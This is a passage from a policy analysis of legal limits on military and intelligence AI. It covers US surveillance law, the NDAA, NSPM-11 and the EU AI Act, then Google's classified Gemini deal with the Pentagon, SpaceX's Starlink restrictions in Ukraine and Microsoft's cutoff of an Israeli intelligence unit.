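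| List the people at a protest | The Privacy Act restricts keeping such a record, with exceptions | The list is a by-product of profiles that already exist |
| Arrest someone on it | Requires probable cause | A confident summary may hide weak evidence |

The dispute over the purchase centers on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case. The Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company, because these records reveal so much about the person's life. The ruling probably offers less protection than Astral Codex Ten suggests in treating it as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to analyse data it has bought. The police in *Carpenter* had compelled the company to hand over the records, and the Court did not decide whether buying them is different. It also said that it was not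 considering collection methods that involve foreign affairs or national security.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. Supporters of this position argue that nobody is forced to sell, and that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records. Critics reply that the intrusion the Court described is the same however the government gets the data. They add that buying the data sidesteps the Stored Communications Act, which bars phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government but does not cover most data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also rarely restricts these purchases, since an agency that buys existing records is not normally conducting electronic surveillance. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect publicly available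 information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities defined to include anything the public can buy.

The claim that no law applies is weakest for the protest list. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. The act makes exceptions if a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees, or the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception can be broad, and an agency that expects violence at a protest will probably invoke it. The act lets people sue, but they can hardly do so if they don't know that a classified database contains their name. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

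AI matters here mainly because it makes the analysis cheap. As an illustration, if an analyst needs four hours to build one profile, a million profiles would take about 2,000 analysts a year. A model that produced each profile for ten cents would do the same job for $100,000. If 1 per cent of the profiles were wrong, they would misdescribe 10,000 people. Astral Codex Ten argues that scale and cost were previously the strongest deterrent to this kind of search, and imagines a model giving every citizen a score for presumed loyalty. An older keyword search would have missed anyone who avoided the obvious words.

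So Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up is well founded for buying data and profiling people, but less so for some of what an agency might do next. The government can fairly answer that Congress has known about data brokers for years and could restrict them.

### What Congress enacted and what the president withdrew

Congress has legislated on military AI mostly through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains several rules relevant to operational use.

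Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers under Directive 3000.09 to Congress. The Pentagon can still grant waivers, but the requirement makes it harder to do so without Congress knowing. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the section also gives lawmakers more insight into the department's legal analysis of autonomous weapons.

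Section 1533 directs the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, the team was due by June 2026 and its assessment framework is due by June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles, and the Pentagon will use it to assess all its major AI systems. It could eventually ease some of the developers' worries about reliability. Kraus warns, however, that the department may apply it less cautiously than the text suggests, given Hegseth's emphasis on speed. Under his 30-day target for new models, many will also reach the armed forces before the framework exists.

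Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to evaluate the AI that the agency buys or builds, but gives little guidance on how. Section 6603 concerns publicly available models, such as ChatGPT, that agencies run on classified systems. The section's testing standards are for common uses, such as translation and recognising objects in images. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), they must cover qualities including safety, fairness, accountability and "lawfulness". Section 6603 explicitly gives intelligence officials no authority to direct a vendor to alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

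These provisions require agencies to test, document and report, but do not list things that an agency may never do with a model. The act's outright bans mostly concern suppliers. Section 1532, for example, bars DeepSeek and other Chinese systems from the Pentagon, with case-by-case waivers. One ban does concern operations. WilmerHale notes that section 1654 prohibits missile defences that rely on a subscription or pay-per-use service to intercept a target, because Congress regards interception as a job for the government itself.

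The executive branch had a list of prohibited uses for a time. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House issued an accompanying framework. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It covered both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and its first prohibition would have applied directly to the list of protesters.

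That list is no longer in force. White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The prohibitions lasted a little over 19 months. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, so there may be limits that the public cannot read.

NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give the armed forces the best AI while ensuring that they use it responsibly. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, calls the commitments lip service.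 The wording on surveillance partly supports this criticism, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not settle whether buying location data is lawful. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Military AI under European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is far more detailed than any AI statute in the United States, but it largely leaves military use alone. Article 2(3) preserves the member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as organisations market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself. It also covers a system that is not on the EU market if its output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The reason given in the preamble is that international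 law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

Because of the word "exclusively", the act can cover a product for one customer but not for another. For example, a company might sell face recognition software to police forces. If an army uses the same software at a checkpoint abroad, the act doesn't cover the army's use, but the company must still meet the act's requirements for the product it sells to the police. The company must also comply if it markets the software to both from the start, though the army's use remains excluded.

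If an army lends the police a system built only for the battlefield, the act applies when the police use it to watch a demonstration, even if the loan is temporary. The preamble makes the police responsible for ensuring that the system complies. They would also face the act's tight limits on live face recognition in public places. Cases between policing and national security are difficult because a government may describe the same operation as either.

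Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", but the act places separate duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, such as documenting the model and, for the most powerful ones, assessing serious risks. On the plain wording, a developer that sells a model commercially in Europe keeps those duties even if a European army is among its customers, though they do not govern how the army uses the model. The act also leaves developers free to refuse military work, so a usage policy matters as much in a European defence contract as in an American one, unless national law provides otherwise.

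The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. It also lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international human rights law and the state's democratic institutions. A state could therefore exempt an intelligence agency's profiling system from the convention, but it would still be bound by its human rights treaties, including their protection of privacy.

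## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its return to classified work

In 2018 Google gave up its Pentagon contract for Project Maven after its staff protested. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Military drones record more video than analysts can watch. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, used AI to search the footage for objects such as vehicles, and the results helped the military choose targets. Google worked on it under a contract worth a few million dollars. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), managers resisted at first but then chose not to renew the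 contract. Letting a contract expire was the easiest way for a supplier to leave.

Palantir took over the work. Maven has since become a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and it includes the platform on which Claude reportedly proposed targets in Iran. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Google's withdrawal kept its engineers out of the programme, but the military went on using AI to find targets. Google also lost any influence it might have had over how the Pentagon tested and used the software.

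The protest had more effect on Google's own rules. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), former research scientist Alex Turner quotes the AI principles Google adopted in 2018. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner says the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year. DeepMind and several of its leaders also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

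Google's ban on weapons covered only technology principally meant to injure people, so the company could arguably have sold the Pentagon access to a general-purpose model without breaking the rule.

### How Google came back

Google resumed large-scale business with the Pentagon before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the armed forces.

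On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage that excluded weapons and surveillance. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replies that a company can help democracies without accepting every use they ask for. That is true in principle, but by 2026 the Pentagon was pressing every supplier to accept all lawful uses, and Google could not count on getting a contract with firm limits.

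The revised principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights. They also commit Google to considering whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of two explicit bans. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise not to build weapons more easily than whether it has weighed benefits against harms correctly, and the company can reach a different answer each time.

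By the end of 2025, Gemini was available on GenAI.mil, and in March 2026 Google added agents that could do routine jobs on unclassified networks. Under secretary Emil Michael said classified and top secret networks would come next (Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026)).

Some officials still distrusted Google as a supplier in 2026 because it had withdrawn from Project Maven in 2018. The New York Times reported that March, in a passage Turner quotes, that they feared Google might "bow out again" even if it agreed to broad military use.

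### What Google signed in April 2026

During the negotiations, Google asked for additional contract language to prevent certain uses, Woo reported in The Information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026), the wording under discussion would have prevented Gemini's use in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop.

Google and the Pentagon signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to a Bloomberg source (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software send them requests. The full text is not public, and most of what is known about it comes from The Information, although a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner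 (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

The reported contract text mentions two uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons, which it takes to include choosing targets. It describes the system as one that "is not intended" for either use and "should not be used" that way, but adds the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

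The veto clause matters most in cases that nobody foresaw, where it gives the Pentagon the right to make any lawful decision. Because Google must adjust its filters, it can't use its safety systems to take that right back.

Google defended the agreement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Its spokesperson said the company helps government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The company also said it still opposed using AI for autonomous weapons, or for domestic mass surveillance, unless people properly oversaw it. Pentagon officials say they want neither mass surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons. They also wanted several suppliers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal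 Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*).

More than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter on the day of the signing. They asked him to reject all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Some of the deal's critics thought this went too far. Turner signed the letter but didn't think refusing all classified contracts was the right limit.

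### A statement of intent and a prohibition

A prohibition in a contract is a promise, so a customer who ignores it breaches the contract. A statement of intent records what the parties expect or consider proper. It may help a court interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the contract, but a customer who acts against it hasn't necessarily broken a promise.

Lawyers usually write prohibitions with "shall not" or "may not". "Should not" normally expresses advice, and experts told Nolan that Google's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google could argue in court that the sentence is binding because it reportedly begins "the parties agree that", which a judge might take as a sign that both sides meant to be bound. But the argument would probably fail, because the same contract permits use for any lawful purpose and denies Google a veto.

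Suppose an officer asks Gemini to rank the vehicles in a drone's video feed, and software then sends the top ten to armed drones without anyone checking the list. This would breach a contract that read "the government shall not use the system to select targets without human approval". Under the reported wording, the Pentagon could answer that the strike was lawful, that Google has no say in operations, and that the commander who set the area and type of target had exercised "appropriate" oversight, a term as vague here as it is in Directive 3000.09.

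The contract's phrase about human oversight comes after both surveillance and weapons, so it may apply to both. If it does, the contract does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervises it appropriately.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's agreement seemed to contain some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He also reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken those assurances.

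The Next Web reports that Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks, so even a firm prohibition would have been hard for Google to enforce. A binding prohibition could still influence the Pentagon's own lawyers when they review a proposed use, and an inspector or a whistleblower could cite it afterwards.

Before Google signed, Turner had drafted a stricter alternative, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The 25-page proposal would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body inside Google would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by up to ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed when they did. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate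 the draft, but Turner says they never did. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposal, and thinks Google should then have declined the contract.

### The drone swarm contest

Google did refuse one piece of military work in 2026. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would let commanders direct drone swarms by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. On 11 February Google told the government that it was leaving the contest, citing a lack of resources. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg later reviewed internal records and reported that the decision had followed an ethics review. Bloomberg's report came out on 28 April, the day Google confirmed its classified agreement.

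The review took place a year after Google dropped its ban on weapons, so the looser principles had not made every weapons project acceptable. Even Turner, who otherwise harshly criticizes Google's ethics process, accepts that it has some effect.

Google seems to distinguish between selling access to a general model and building a weapon, and the distinction has some basis. Engineers who build a control system for a swarm know its purpose because they have to design and test it for that use. A company that sells general access supplies the same model to soldiers and accountants. A DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on something like a drone. Turning one into a weapon would take much more work, which Google can decline to do.

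On a classified network, however, the Pentagon or another contractor can build the system Google refused to build, with Gemini as its most important component. General-purpose models are already good at turning ordinary language into structured commands, so a contractor could connect Gemini to a swarm's control software through the API and send the resulting instructions to the drones by radio. The agreement would allow this if the use was lawful, and Google might never know about it.

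Google's ethics reviewers could judge the drone contest because the Pentagon had described what it wanted. They can't judge "any lawful government purpose" in the same way. As Turner points out, Google has promised to weigh benefits against harms, but it can't weigh the harms of uses it doesn't know about. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon had "only API access", but API access is a way of sending requests to the model and doesn't limit what the Pentagon may request.

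The duty to adjust safety filters weakens the distinction further. If Gemini refuses a request about targets and the Pentagon asks for a change, Google's engineers will have to modify the product so that it can help with targeting. Adapting a model for military use in this way is much closer to the work that the ethics review rejected.

### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

Workers had more bargaining power in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened them, and that companies now hope AI may replace some engineers. She also said that Google learned from the Maven protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Their closure makes it harder to organise a petition with 4,000 signatures.

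The 2026 protest was also smaller and came later. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018. One researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement because Google never clearly announced it. Turner learned of the signing at 11.45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. In 2018, staff were protesting against a contract that was already running and would soon need renewal, so they had time to build support and managers could easily end the work by letting the contract expire.

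Nolan reports that Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms. That doesn't fully explain its decision, because Palantir was ready to replace Google in 2018 too. The bigger change was how much Google risked by refusing. Leaving Maven lost it a few million dollars. By April 2026, it had much more government business to lose, and the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing similar terms. In March, Turner had warned managers that Google would sign, citing its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it, but they assured him that it would not. Google has not said how much these risks influenced its decision, but they gave it a strong motive that it lacked in 2018.

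Turner had concluded early that petitions would fail and that Google would care more about losing a few people it could hardly replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to the New York Times, the brief added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. Turner believes the brief helped slow the talks, which is plausible but hard to prove.

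The final contract contained no binding concessions, so Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean could have made the threat privately and failed. If a larger group of senior staff had threatened to leave, Google could have offered each of them a large bonus to stay, and anyone who doubted the others' resolve would have had a reason to accept.

The resignations began after Google had signed the agreement. Turner left, as did René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, who said that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the agreement. In October two more DeepMind employees resigned in protest. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with the Israeli military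 as well as the Pentagon (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. Google replied that it reviews all public sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policy, and that it forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

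These departures may hurt Google's research, but they put little pressure on the Pentagon, which has other suppliers. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer, but if Sankar is right, Google's staff would have had to persuade several companies at once to keep such models out of classified work.

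## Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel: suppliers that restricted a military customer

Google left Project Maven by letting a contract run out, which gave the Pentagon time to find another supplier. SpaceX and Microsoft, by contrast, restricted services that a military was already using. SpaceX limited where and how Ukrainian forces could use Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2025, Microsoft shut off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit. Although Starlink is a communications service rather than AI, it is the best-documented test of the Pentagon's fear that an AI developer could interrupt an operation.

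### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

When Russia invaded in February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out the satellite system that Ukraine's military was using. Digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov publicly asked SpaceX chief Elon Musk for help, and Musk activated Starlink in Ukraine within hours. By July 2023, the army, hospitals, businesses and aid groups there had more than 42,000 Starlink terminals, according to a New York Times investigation that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Soldiers said the time between finding a target and hitting it had fallen from nearly 20 minutes to about one, because artillery crews, commanders and pilots could all watch the same drone footage.

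SpaceX knows the location of every terminal, so it can geofence the service, making it work on one side of a line on the map and not on the other. As the front moved, SpaceX had to keep redrawing the line.

At first, no military contract set the terms of SpaceX's Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX covered some of the costs, and the United States and other allies paid the rest. In September 2022 the company told the Pentagon that it could not continue the arrangement, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next 12 months. Rose Law Group Reporter (2023) reprints a New Yorker article in which a senior defence official recalls that Musk "could turn it off at any given moment". In late 2022, about 1,300 terminals bought through a British supplier stopped working because Ukraine could not pay the monthly fee of $2,500 for each. Non-payment is an ordinary reason to cut off a customer,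 but it still left the units using those terminals without a connection.

### What happened near Crimea and Kherson

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships in the Crimean port of Sevastopol with explosive sea drones, and asked Elon Musk to provide Starlink coverage there. He refused, as he has confirmed. The dispute was over whether he had also switched off existing coverage. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described a secret order to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", and Isaacson then withdrew the claim, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea (TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*).

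Musk said he refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023) and because US sanctions on Crimea forbade the connection without government approval. The Kyiv Independent reports him saying that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to turn it on. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions applied but had received no answer by the time it published. If they applied, the decision belonged to the US government; otherwise, Musk made it alone. Copp (2023) points out in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that Musk had no military contract at the time, so he broke no promise to a military either way.

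A Reuters investigation, published in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), described a more serious incident. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. One dated the order to 30 September 2022, and the other two to around then. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav because of the outage.

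SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error. Musk had written on X a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The New York Times had given a milder account in 2023: troops advancing on Kherson ran into the geofence, Fedorov and the armed forces asked SpaceX to restore service, and it responded "very promptly". Both accounts could be partly true, because troops at the front could hardly tell a deliberate shutdown from coverage that lagged behind their advance. But a deliberate shutdown seems likely, because Reuters had sources with inside knowledge of the company's decision as well as people who lost their connection. Its sources are anonymous, and it could not establish Musk's motive or how long the outage lasted. The three insiders believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, which some senior US officials feared too. Ukraine later retook Beryslav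 and the city of Kherson.

The soldiers did not know why they had lost their connection. It could have been a technical fault or another Russian cyberattack. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them little.

### What the Pentagon's contract changed

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly confirmed that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with Starlink, but she did not say what they were (Roulette (2023), *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" (C4ISRNET (2023)). According to a news report copied by the blog MesaZona (2023), she accepted the military's use of Starlink for communications and objected only to offensive uses.

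That distinction is hard to apply. A terminal in a command post that carries a drone's video to an artillery crew is a communications device, but it also helps the crew hit its target. The terms of service quoted in the same report were also vague. They described Starlink as "not designed or intended" for use with weapons, a statement of intent like the one in Google's agreement for Gemini. But SpaceX didn't need a firm prohibition, because it could enforce its preferences by changing the network. Anthropic had a firm ban but no technical means of enforcing it.

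In June 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a deal to buy 400 to 500 new Starlink terminals with service for Ukraine. Two people familiar with the deal told the New York Times that the Pentagon, not SpaceX, would decide where in Ukraine they worked. The terms are secret, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could also use the terminals for strikes that SpaceX would otherwise have blocked.

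For those terminals, the deal gave the Pentagon the right to decide questions the contract left open, at least about coverage. If troops advanced beyond the coverage area, a US official could extend it without asking Musk. But the new terminals were only about 1 per cent of those in Ukraine, and SpaceX kept its discretion over the rest. SpaceX also still ran the satellites, so it could have cut off the Pentagon's terminals. Doing so would now have broken a contract with one of its biggest customers, whereas a cutoff in 2022 would not have broken any contract.

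Even with a contract in place, a supplier and a military can disagree over price and permitted use. SpaceX sells the Pentagon a military version of Starlink, called Starshield, under a 2023 agreement. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, Reuters) reported that within weeks of the start of the 2026 bombing campaign, SpaceX executives told officials they were underpaying. The Pentagon was paying about $5,000 per terminal to connect LUCAS drones, which fly into their targets and explode. SpaceX thought the drones belonged closer to the aircraft tier, at about $25,000. The Pentagon eventually agreed to pay, according to Quartz (2026). *'It's a Direct Violation of Terms of Service'* (International Business Times UK) reported that Musk also said using Starlink on the drones violated its terms of service. The article also carries a statement that the Reuters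 claims were "simply not based in reality".

If Reuters is right, this is close to Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine. SpaceX may have had a fair point about the tier, since drones fly. But the Pentagon had to settle the question during a war, with weapons that already relied on the network.

### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

Microsoft's case began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published their reporting. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, along with leaked company documents. They described how Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had previously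 stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. A separate, customised area of Azure allowed it to store the calls of almost everyone in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources said the unit's aim was "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. One person listening full time would need 100,000 years to hear that much, which is why AI mattered to the project. The documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The unit reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate the material it collected, and could then check the results against Israel's own AI targeting systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

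Three intelligence sources said that the archive had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the archive. The Israeli military replied that it works with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and follows international law. It later said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's later findings.

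### Finding a breach without reading the data

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The dispute was about the facts, and nobody argued that recording a whole population's calls might fall outside that ban. Microsoft had trouble establishing the facts because it also promises not to look at customers' content.

Microsoft (2025) had already said, in a statement of 15 May 2025, that an internal review and a review by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Like the earlier reviewers, Covington did not examine the ministry's files, and it worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and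 messages.

A cloud company charges for what customers use, so its records show how much storage each one takes up, in which country, and what other services it pays for. The company can know this without looking at the stored data. The amount of storage alone proves little, since thousands of terabytes could be satellite images or backups, but the records could confirm or contradict claims about a particular unit, place and kind of service. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

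Microsoft was able to check an allegation against its records, but its first review had not uncovered the breach. Staff closer to the customer might have reported it earlier. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft says it was unaware of the surveillance. According to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. OpenAI could face the same problem because it relies partly on employees with security clearances to notice misuse, and the people best placed to see a breach may also be the most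 sympathetic to the customer.

### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept

Microsoft disabled some of one unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It did not name the unit publicly, but Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that it had told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the defence ministry and still supplies software, professional services, Azure, AI tools such as translation, and protection against cyberattacks. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the company had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit". The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them (SecurityWeek).

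The Guardian reported that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the country after the August article, before Microsoft's decision, and that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's main competitor. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have every reason to say so, but a customer with several weeks' warning and another cloud provider to move to probably doesn't lose much. As with Google and Maven, the work continued after the supplier ended its part in it.

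The consequences inside Microsoft lasted longer. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after headquarters reviewed the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, and several other managers also left, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. In June Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, with its findings unchanged. The ministry had had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but the summary does not say how it responded. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive projects, clearer rules for staff with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. EFF, a digital rights group, had complained in May that Microsoft still had not explained exactly which services it had suspended, and the summary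 did not list them.

The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reports that military computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one is up for renewal at the end of 2026. Amazon and Google serve the Israeli government under a dedicated contract called Nimbus, for which they built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Like the Pentagon with Starlink, Israel preferred suppliers whose terms it had negotiated in advance.

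### What a supplier can switch off

SpaceX and Microsoft could restrict a military customer because they ran the services themselves. A developer has less control once it copies its model onto a customer's closed network.

| | Starlink | Azure | A model on a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Where each terminal is and how it moves | How much storage and which services a customer uses | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |
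| What it can stop at once | Service to an area or a terminal | A subscription | Nothing |
| What it can withhold later | The whole service | The whole service | New versions, repairs and support |

Microsoft made the same distinction in May 2025, when it said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. The distinction also applies to AI, since a developer can switch off a chatbot that runs in its own data centre as easily as Microsoft can switch off Azure.

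This matters for the US government's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Kherson is good evidence that a supplier may interrupt a battle if it has the means, but it doesn't show whether a particular supplier does. A developer could build in a cutoff beforehand, such as a licence that expires, so a customer would have to check for one before relying on the model.

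### The fear of dependence and the right to stop

Copp quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying in September 2023 that without assurances, commercial systems are a convenience in peacetime but "not something we can rely upon in wartime". A commander can plan around a weak radio or a shortage of shells, but not around a private decision that might come at any moment and without explanation. If Reuters is right, soldiers at Beryslav were exposed because someone on another continent, who did not have to answer to Ukrainian or American voters, had made a judgment about nuclear escalation.

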